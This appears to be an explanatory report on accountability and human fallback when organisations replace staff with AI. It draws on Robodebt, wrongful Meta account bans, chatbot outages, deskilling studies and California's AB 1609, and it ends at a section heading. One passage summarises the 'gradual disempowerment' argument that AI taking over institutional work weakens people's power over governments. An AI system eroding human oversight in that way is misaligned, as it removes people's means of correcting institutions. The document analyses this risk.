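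Liability does less to prevent mistakes than the ruling might suggest. Moffatt had a screenshot, a loss that was easy to calculate and the patience to pursue a claim for 15 months. If a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and five of them went to the tribunal, the airline would pay about $4,000 and keep nearly $650,000 in extra fares. If a medical chatbot wrongly reassured someone, that person might never connect the advice with later harm, and their family might have no record of the conversation. For liability to work in cases of serious harm, organisations would at least have to keep transcripts and let the people concerned see them.

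### The responsibility gap

Air Canada could easily have checked what its chatbot told people about bereavement fares, but other mistakes are much harder to predict. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we usually hold people responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict a machine that changes its behaviour through learning, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines, which was unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

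Critics reply that people create these gaps and can close them. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argued that whether a gap appears depends on how people assign responsibility, and that complex technology does not make one inevitable. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that there are several ways to hold someone responsible, such as demanding an answer or a change in behaviour, and that these remain available when a machine does something its owner did not expect.

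For organisations that replace staff, the critics have the better case. After a trial, the agency that runs the benefits helpline knows roughly how many callers its AI will misjudge, though not which ones. If it expects the AI to miss one urgent call in ten and goes ahead, it has accepted those misses, as it accepted the advisers' misses before. That may have been the right decision, but the agency can't claim the misses were unforeseeable.

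Matthias's argument is stronger about personal blame. If a careful company tests a system well and it still fails in a way nobody imagined, there may be no individual who deserves punishment, and a bereaved family may find a payment from the company a poor substitute. A more ordinary gap in accountability arises when several organisations share a system, as NEDA and its supplier did with the chatbot Tessa. A contract that named who had to approve changes could have prevented their dispute over the upgrade, which had little to do with the nature of learning machines.

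### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation loses its means of correcting mistakes. Robodebt was rule-based automation, not modern AI, and anyone who knew its fixed formula could have predicted the result. The official inquiry called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme is therefore evidence about removing the staff who check decisions, but it provides little evidence of how well a language model would make them.

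People on welfare had to report their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with yearly figures from the tax office, which do not show when someone earned the money. The department assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, a method called "income averaging". The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this was unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

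A simplified example shows how averaging income could create a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns nothing from July to December and correctly receives the full $500 for 13 fortnights. In January the student stops claiming and takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight until June. The year's earnings are $26,000, which averages $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. On that income the benefit would have been only $50, so the formula produces an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, even though the student owes nothing.

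Before the scheme, a compliance officer would have investigated the discrepancy and contacted the student, who could have explained about the job. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that the online phase of the scheme had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. The department took people out of the process so that it could make a year's worth of interventions in a week, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. The department also reversed the burden of proof. Since the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, people might have to find payslips more than five years old to show they had told the truth.

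APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public servants had also raised concerns, but their superiors dismissed them.

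People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier rulings against income averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using income averaging for everyone else. A service that decides thousands of cases by one rule needs a way to correct the rule as well as individual decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings.

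In four and a half years the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly $4,000 each. The government's statement refers to more than 500,000 victims. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Changing how the department calculated debts was a safety decision, though few officials in 2015 would have described it that way.

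The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, and also reports findings of dishonesty and collusion. Officers who phoned people would have prevented many false debts, but they could not have made the scheme lawful. Senior officials had the power to stop the scheme throughout and did not use it.

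A better automated system could also have prevented most of the harm. It could have requested payslips when it found a mismatch and refused to raise any debt without them. The commission recommended that people affected have a clear path to review, that departments publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that a body with audit powers check such systems for fairness. It did not call for an end to automation. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed since. It claims that people who review some newer automated decisions can only order another assessment, which the system again decides. If so, those reviewers cannot correct a wrong result themselves.

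### Banned accounts at Meta

Meta's users have described a similar problem. One night in March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on an investigation by The New York Times, reports that Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception, rejected Hanson's appeal after a week, and told her she could not request another review.

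Meta never told Hanson which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. An automated system that bans an account because of a post can record the post and quote it in the notice. If the system relies on hundreds of small signals, such as login times and messages to strangers, a useful explanation is harder to write, and a detailed one might teach fraudsters what to avoid. A language model could write a fluent explanation in either case, but it might not match what caused the ban. Human reviewers can also invent reasons after the fact. The user needs a reason specific enough to dispute, for example one that names a date, a post and a rule.

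Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, did have a specific accusation to dispute. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken them over. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the American consumer protection regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. Meta had people who could correct the mistake, but Rodney had no ordinary way to reach them.

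In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook account. She told The Canadian Press that she could talk only to Meta's chatbots (*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *'It feels almost sick to me'*, the AI closed her case without letting her appeal.

Meta denied that AI was to blame for a decline. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, repeated that the new tools make fewer mistakes than staff, and said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a fair objection to using the five cases as evidence that language models are worse moderators. But the older tools were also AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the same investigation. Whichever tool banned Hanson, she still needed someone to consider her appeal properly.

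In the same month as Hanson's ban, Meta announced that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. The users' stories are hard to reconcile with the impression this gives, but they do not prove the statement false, because people could play a key role by writing the rules for appeals or by reading only those that a model flags as difficult. Users also cannot tell from a rejection whether a person wrote it. Meta could show how large a role people play by publishing the share of these appeals that a person reads, how long each review takes and how often the person reverses the ban.

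More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals. The group behind it offers account-recovery services, so it has an interest in the issue, but many people outside the group have also complained. When the Oversight Board considered its first case about a permanent account ban, it received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many believed that no person had been involved even in their appeals, and some said they were rejected within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments cannot show how common wrongful bans are.

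The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concluded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. The Board wanted users to be able to explain in writing why Meta was wrong, and people to review borderline cases first. An effective appeal matters most when a single violation leads to a permanent ban, because the user gets no warning and no second chance. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes one Board member, Michael McConnell, who wrote that users often find appeals "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

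The ban in that case was correct. The account had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta did not review either of them promptly. Meta acted only because she knew people who worked there. Even then, the people who first reviewed her complaint removed an insult but did not deal with the threats, which Meta identified only after a second complaint. The journalist needed someone to correct a wrong decision as badly as wrongly banned users do.

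Human review of every appeal against a permanent ban may be more affordable than it sounds. Suppose a platform bans 100,000 established accounts a month and 2% of the bans are wrong. If all 2,000 wrongly banned users and a tenth of the others appeal, there will be 11,800 appeals a month. At 15 minutes each, about 20 full-time reviewers could handle them. Meta may have many times more appeals, but it also has a many times larger budget.

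In October Meta apologised for blocking the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump. Ströbele Romero reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) that critics accuse the company of censorship because unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. On 2 December the Oversight Board took up another disabled account, whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

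### People who are there to take the blame

Twenty reviewers would help only if they could change the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what can happen otherwise. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to fly in those conditions.

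A reviewer who has 12 seconds for each AI decision is in a similar position. If one of those decisions cuts off a disabled tenant's benefits, the record will show who approved it, but not how little time the reviewer had. The organisation will seem to have kept all four parts of accountability when it has kept only someone to punish. Front-line staff can also face the public's anger at decisions they did not make. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that social workers give more support to the agency's employees as well as to the people it served.

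Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued against relying on human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. They follow bad advice from an algorithm and override good advice, often without noticing how much it has influenced them. Second, the requirement makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to the official who made the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit this evidence for public review.

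Green's argument undermines the idea that an organisation can stay accountable simply by keeping a person on each case. The argument applies less well to a proper appeal. An official who checks an algorithm's output usually sees the same information and has little reason to disagree, but someone who hears an appeal may learn something new, for instance that hackers controlled Rodney's account. A capable model could weigh that evidence too, if the company let it read the evidence and reverse the ban.

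A company can test its appeal reviewers, human or automated, by mixing 100 bans it knows are wrong into their queue. If the reviewers normally reverse only one ban in 500, nearly all the bans may be correct, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. If they reverse 90 of the 100 known errors, the low rate suggests that few bans are wrong. If they reverse only five, they are missing most wrongful bans.

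### Staff who can refuse

Someone who handles cases can also refuse to take part. A clerk may decline to send a letter that is plainly wrong, and an officer may report an unlawful instruction to a regulator or a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to whole institutions, arguing that they serve people partly because they need people to function. Governments need workers who pay taxes, officials who apply the law with some judgment, and soldiers and police who can refuse an order. Even a dictatorship must keep the support of enough of these people. If AI takes over their work, governments will have less reason to care what people want, though elections and courts may formally remain.

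The argument concerns whole societies over many years, and no helpline closure will bring about what it describes. But Robodebt shows the mechanism on a small scale. The department would have needed about 52 times as many officers to carry out a year's worth of interventions by hand every week. Each officer would have seen people who owed nothing, and the department would have needed all of them to carry on anyway. Some surely would have, since people often do what their managers ask. But the software let the department send the letters without finding out how many officers would have objected.

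One reply is that people outside an institution can resist it too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues trace the feedback that pushes a society towards disaster but neglect the conflict and organised resistance that could change its course. Two cases give this some support. Meta restored accounts when a newspaper asked about them, and Robodebt's averaged debts ended after years of criticism and legal challenges, without any mass refusal by staff.

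But outside pressure was slow. Robodebt's critics were already loud in 2016, and the income averaging went on for almost three more years. Outsiders also have to find out what is happening, often from someone inside. Kulveit and colleagues would add that voters and campaigners are easier to ignore when the state no longer depends on their work or their taxes. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline Kulveit and colleagues predict is inevitable, but none to think that public opposition can replace refusal by staff.

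Staff who refuse instructions do not always serve the public. The Boston housing officials who favoured elderly white tenants were also defying an instruction from above. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and more efficient services. When an organisation automates a stage of its work, its staff can no longer obstruct policies at that stage, whether good or bad. Whether this does more good than harm depends on who gives the instructions.

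Developers train models to decline some requests, so AI could also refuse harmful instructions. A model that declined to raise a debt without evidence would have helped the student more than an officer who was afraid to object. But the organisation usually chooses the model and writes its instructions, so it can change either if refusals become inconvenient. It would have to replace or persuade human officers one at a time, and they could talk to a union or a lawyer in the meantime.

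A department can keep some of this protection without assigning a person to every case. If it sends 20,000 debt letters a week, it could require a named official to examine 50 of them at random and sign for the whole batch. If 5% of the debts were false, the official would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that week and would almost certainly find several over a month. The official would need enough time to investigate each case, the authority to stop the batch, and a protected way to report to an outside auditor if a superior overruled them. If a mistake affected only one letter in a thousand, the official would find nothing in 95% of weeks, and the department would have to rely on recipients' complaints.

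## Keeping a human fallback that works

An official who finds false debts in a batch of letters can stop the software, but then someone has to do its work. The same need arises when an AI breaks down or a user refuses to deal with it. A human fallback consists of people who are able and authorised to take over. Organisations use the word for three different arrangements:

- **On-request fallback:** a person for an individual user who asks for one.
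- **Hard-case fallback:** a person for cases the AI cannot handle.
- **Outage fallback:** staff who can run the service while the AI is down.

A company can provide human help to every customer who asks and still be unable to run its service for an hour without AI. A small team can serve the few customers who ask on an ordinary day, but it can't serve everyone at once during an AI outage.

### What 18 people can do

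Suppose a service receives 1,000 contacts an hour, and a person needs eight minutes for each. Handling them all would keep about 133 people fully busy. The service then brings in an AI that resolves 90% of contacts, and keeps 18 staff for the other 100 an hour. Those contacts occupy only about 13 people, so customers who ask for a person rarely wait long.

If the AI stops, the 18 staff can handle 135 contacts an hour, and the other 865 wait. If staff answer in order and nobody gives up, someone who gets in touch two hours into the outage will have 1,730 people ahead of them and wait nearly 13 hours.

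Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 contacts are urgent. Fewer than three of the 18 staff could handle them, but the staff don't know which contacts are urgent. If they answer in order, they will reach only about three of the 20 in the first hour.

Staff have to look at every contact to find all 20 urgent ones. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking 1,000 contacts occupies about eight of the 18 staff, and helping the urgent ones occupies about three. The other seven can deal with around 50 ordinary cases. If each check takes a minute, checking occupies nearly 17 people and leaves too little time for the urgent cases. The 18 staff can help everyone urgent only if each check takes no more than about 55 seconds.

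Staff can probably scan a text message faster than that, but on a phone line they have to answer each call first. A recording that asks people in danger to press a button would save time, but it would miss those who do not know they are in danger. Even if the law excuses long waits in an emergency, those customers still need help.

A partial failure can also overwhelm the staff. They reach their limit when the AI's share of contacts falls from 90% to 86.5%. At 80%, they receive 200 contacts an hour and fall 65 further behind each hour. In February 2026, Fin, a customer service AI that Intercom sells to other businesses, passed more cases than usual to human teams for 48 minutes, according to *Fin Performance Degradation* (2026), a record on the outage-tracking site IsDown.

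### Outages that cut customers off from staff

An outage can also prevent customers from reaching the staff on duty. On 14 April 2026, a database fault in Intercom's American region stopped Fin from answering customers. IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026) reports that the incident lasted 3.8 hours, and that the telephone version of Fin could not transfer callers to people and ended calls with error messages. According to Intercom's updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Intercom incident* (2026), at one point Fin was replying to customers again but still could not pass them to a human agent.

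During that stage, a customer could get a fluent answer but could not reach the person they needed. Extra staff would not have helped that customer, because the faulty software controlled the transfer.

Pharmacies that use the phone company VOXO had a similar problem on the evening of 28 October. For about 45 minutes, some calls handled by VOXO's AI agent dropped or failed to reach pharmacy staff. Pingoru's *AI Agent calls degraded* (2026) attributes the failures to an outage at an outside voice provider and reports that calls that did not use the AI were unaffected. A pharmacy with a direct number that bypassed the AI could probably have kept taking calls. Neither incident record mentions harm to a customer. Most people can wait 45 minutes for a repeat prescription, but someone who has just taken the wrong dose needs help sooner.

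Staff may still have a backlog to clear after the AI comes back. After Fin failed again on 21 April, Intercom promised changes so that interrupted conversations would resume automatically, sparing its customers' support teams a "manual recovery burden". In the invented service, 3,460 contacts would be waiting after four hours. If the AI could pick them up and resolve 90%, staff would have 346 left. They could handle only 35 more an hour than usual, so clearing these would take about ten hours. If the AI couldn't resume the old contacts, clearing all 3,460 would take about 100 hours.

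### Why staff lose the ability to take over

Besides enough people, a fallback for outages needs current skills, authority, practice, and a way to reach records without the AI. Skills are the hardest of these to keep, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms.

Bainbridge argued that designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently if they seldom need it. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, which classroom lessons can't replace. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than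 they needed before automation, but by then their skills have faded.

Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine also lacks a feel for what is happening at that moment, so they have to act with very little information. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

These losses may take years to appear. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the time, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. The invented service might cope with an outage in its first year, because its 18 staff used to answer routine contacts. If most of them have left five years later, their successors may never have answered routine contacts themselves.

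The comparison with a control room has limits, because staff who take 100 difficult contacts an hour are not idly watching dials. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The 18 will probably stay good at handling difficult customers. They are more likely to forget routine procedures and what an ordinary contact looks like. An agent who sees only suspected frauds may start to suspect fraud everywhere, which is a serious handicap when there are 1,000 contacts to sort.

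Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may require the most training, because people rarely have to step in. If an AI fails only once every two years, the people who take over from it won't stay in practice the way they would if it failed every week.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known recent evidence about fading skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

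*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

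Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The AI may not have caused all of this drop, or any of it. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres had room for more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

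Even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced. This would be expected if something other than the AI had reduced detection in every examination, but it could also happen if doctors who relied on the AI searched less carefully. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed. In a reply to a letter of the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

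A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI for colonoscopies and then stopped (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

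| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the inexperienced doctors' last period came about 17 months after their first, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did few examinations in the last period, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps.

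Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that gives up AI permanently, but it would be less reassuring for one that relies on staff to take over during an outage. An outage interrupts regular AI use without warning, so the Polish comparison is closer to what those staff would face.

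Other evidence suggests that working with AI can teach people. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre. Doctors there did not get worse at examinations without AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The research team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Customer support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also stayed fast when their AI assistant stopped working.

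In all these cases, AI supplemented people who still did the whole job. Helpline staff who no longer take routine calls lose much more practice than a doctor who still examines every patient. None of these studies measures how much skill such staff would lose, or how quickly.

### Authority and records

Staff who take over from the AI need the same authority it had, for example to approve refunds or block stolen cards. Someone on every shift also needs authority to switch the AI off. A duty manager who has to wake an executive for permission may let it keep giving dangerous advice until morning.

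That person has to know that something is wrong. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but the failure during Fin's partial recovery in April was not obvious, because customers were getting answers while transfers were failing. The invented service could catch this with a simple alarm that goes off after ten minutes without a transfer. It normally transfers about 17 contacts in that time, so a gap that long would almost certainly mean a fault.

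Staff who normally read an AI summary of each case may also be unable to see the customer's history when the AI is unavailable. Bainbridge warned that operators who were used to computer-generated displays might similarly lose them in an emergency. One suggestion at the time was to show the most important information on separate displays wired directly to the plant. A helpline could keep a plain, searchable copy of its records on a separate system and a printed list of phone numbers for the ambulance service and its own duty teams.

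### Whether a reserve is worth the money

Managers can reasonably object that a full reserve would be too expensive. The invented service would need 115 more people to match its old capacity. Employing them around the clock at £20 an hour would cost about £20 million a year. If the AI is down for 20 hours a year, the reserve would cost £1 million for each hour of outage.

The reserve would probably perform badly too, since people who wait all year for an outage get no practice. Bainbridge thought jobs like this were among the worst, "very boring but very responsible". But the service can leave most contacts until the AI returns, as long as it finds the 20 urgent ones each hour. It can prepare for that in several cheaper ways.

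**Rotation.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Similarly, the AI could pass 20 randomly chosen routine contacts an hour to staff, about one for each person. This would take nearly three people's time, and the 18 staff have almost five people's time to spare. They would be busy 89% of the time instead of 74%, so customers would wait longer at peak hours. But staff would keep handling ordinary cases, and managers would have new human decisions to compare with the AI's.

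**Drills.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measure performance with and without AI separately. Turning off the AI at a busy time would leave 865 people an hour waiting, so the service should begin with old contacts, which puts no customer at risk. It could give the 18 staff 1,000 old contacts to sort in an hour, including 20 that later proved urgent. If staff find only 12 of the 20 urgent ones, managers will know that the plan does not work.

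To test the telephones, the backup records and the duty manager's authority, the service has to actually turn the AI off at a quiet time, with someone ready to turn it back on. Sorting old contacts does not test these. The service should also vary what goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies, such as how to sort a queue, more than set responses to particular failures.

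**Shared pools.** Staff with other jobs can form a reserve without sitting idle. Commonwealth Bank improvised one when it put team leaders on the phones. If the invented service trains 40 employees from other departments, it can handle 435 contacts an hour during an outage instead of 135. They would need regular shifts to stay in practice, and their own work would stop during an outage. Several organisations could share a pool to reduce the cost, but if they all rent the same AI, they will all need the pool at once when it fails.

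**A second AI system.** A backup AI could take all 1,000 contacts, which no affordable human reserve can do, but it may fail at the same time as the main one. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected companies using the centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

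A company that used Claude with ChatGPT as its backup might have lost both that morning. Such coincidences seem to be rare, since *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) calls it unusual for all three to fail at once. Google's Gemini had no officially reported outage, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026), so a company with Gemini as its backup would probably have kept running.

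How much a second AI helps depends heavily on how often the two fail together. Suppose each is down for 44 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of their downtime overlaps, both will be down for 4.4 hours, 20 times as long. That is still a tenth of the downtime with one system, so a backup AI is probably the best way to keep handling routine contacts during an outage. The service has to test the backup for safety as thoroughly as the main system, because the two may handle urgent contacts differently.

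A second AI is no help if the phone connection between callers and the AI fails, as it did at VOXO, or if both AIs need a database that has stopped working. It may also not help when an organisation withdraws an AI for giving harmful advice, as the eating disorders charity did, because another model may make the same mistake. In those cases the service needs its 18 people, a direct phone line and a copy of the records.

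## Laws and policies that require access to a human

A company might keep 18 people and a direct phone line because its managers think they are worth the money, or because the law requires it. Some laws give customers a way to reach a person when they want help. Others require a person to oversee an automated decision, or to reconsider it when someone objects.

The table compares six adopted laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data.

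| Law | Who is covered | What triggers access | How fast | Can the person change the outcome? | Skill required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Firms with revenue above $500 million | Customer asks | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Not required | None | Public prosecutors, up to $10,000 a violation |
| EU, distance financial contracts | Firms selling financial services online | Consumer asks | No set time | Not required; the person explains the contract | None stated | National authorities |
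| Spain, customer service law | Large firms and basic services | Caller asks | 3 minutes for 95% of calls, on average | Firm must settle complaints within 15 working days | Training | Consumer authorities |
| EU, DSA Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except small ones | User appeals | "Timely" | Yes | Appropriate qualifications | Fines up to 6% of turnover |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that automate significant decisions | Person asks or objects | Usually one month | Yes | Competence, according to official guidance | Fines up to 4% of turnover |
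| EU, AI Act oversight duties | Organisations using high-risk AI | Nothing, since the overseer is already in place | No set time | Yes | Competence and training | Fines up to 3% of turnover |

The customer service laws in California and Spain set short deadlines but require little of the person who answers. The DSA and the GDPR require a person who can change a decision, but a review may take weeks. When a thief is moving a customer's savings, the customer needs to quickly reach someone who can block the account. None of the six laws clearly guarantees both a fast response and a person with the power to act.

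### What AB 1609 requires

California's Assembly Bill 1609 is the most detailed American law on access to a human. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026).

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. It applies only to paid services with no free option, so it probably would not have helped someone who lost an ordinary Instagram account in the 2026 breach.

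A covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel. A common command, a menu choice or a spoken request meets this duty. When a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each wait below 15 minutes and the total wait, including queues for a more senior agent, below an hour.

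The business may not present a chatbot as human. It must disclose that the customer is dealing with a machine if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A business that serves customers online and has a customer service phone line must also post the number on its website.

These duties apply during the business's normal customer service hours. The definition refers to ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. A customer who discovers a theft at midnight may therefore have to wait until morning.

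There are many exceptions:

- The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.
- A business does not have to open a channel that it did not offer on 1 January 2027.
- Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour.
- Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about health care, including appointments and bills.
- Credit reporting agencies and lines reserved for other businesses are exempt.
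- Telephone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules are exempt.

The law also excuses a business that cannot comply because of an emergency or an outage of computer or telephone systems. This is reasonable when a storm has cut off a call centre. But if the AI stops working and the company has kept too few people to answer everyone, it may be able to blame the outage for waits it could have prevented with better planning.

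Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text does not specify whether each customer who fails to reach a person counts as a separate violation. For 1,000 such customers, the maximum penalty would be almost $10 million if a court counted each one separately, but $5,000 if it counted a single violation.

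A business satisfies the good-faith requirement if it designs and uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to achieve compliance. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the business's arrangements were inadequate, which a long wait alone would not prove.

The law covers three of the five parts of an escalation path: the trigger, the channel and the time limit. It does not require the agent to see the history of the case or to have authority to solve the problem, because it defines "customer service agent" as any person who provides customer service or support for the business.

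### How five minutes became fifteen

The bill was much stricter when Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democratic state assembly member, introduced it in January 2026. His office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026) promised a live representative within five minutes of a request, both online and by phone. The table shows how the main provisions changed.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Enacted in September |
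|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Limit on total hold time | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Duty on the business | Must comply | Good-faith effort | Good-faith effort, with "commercially reasonable" standards sufficient |
| Telephone line | Must offer one | Must post the number if it has one | Must post the number if it has one |
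| Complaints process | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 a violation | $10,000 a violation | $5,000, then $10,000 |

Zbur's first draft also called for "tracking mechanisms" to check whether companies complied, but these were gone by March. In June the legislature removed the attorney general's power to write detailed regulations, which might have restored the mechanisms.

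One change made the final law stronger by letting a prosecutor act on a single violation. The March version punished only businesses with a "pattern or practice" of violations.

For a customer in danger, the option of an appointment will usually matter more than the extra ten minutes. The June version and those after it let companies choose to offer an appointment, with no exception for urgent cases. A company could therefore comply by giving a Monday appointment to someone who reports at four on a Friday afternoon that a thief has entered their account.

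The final version passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 58 to 18.

### The union's case for the law

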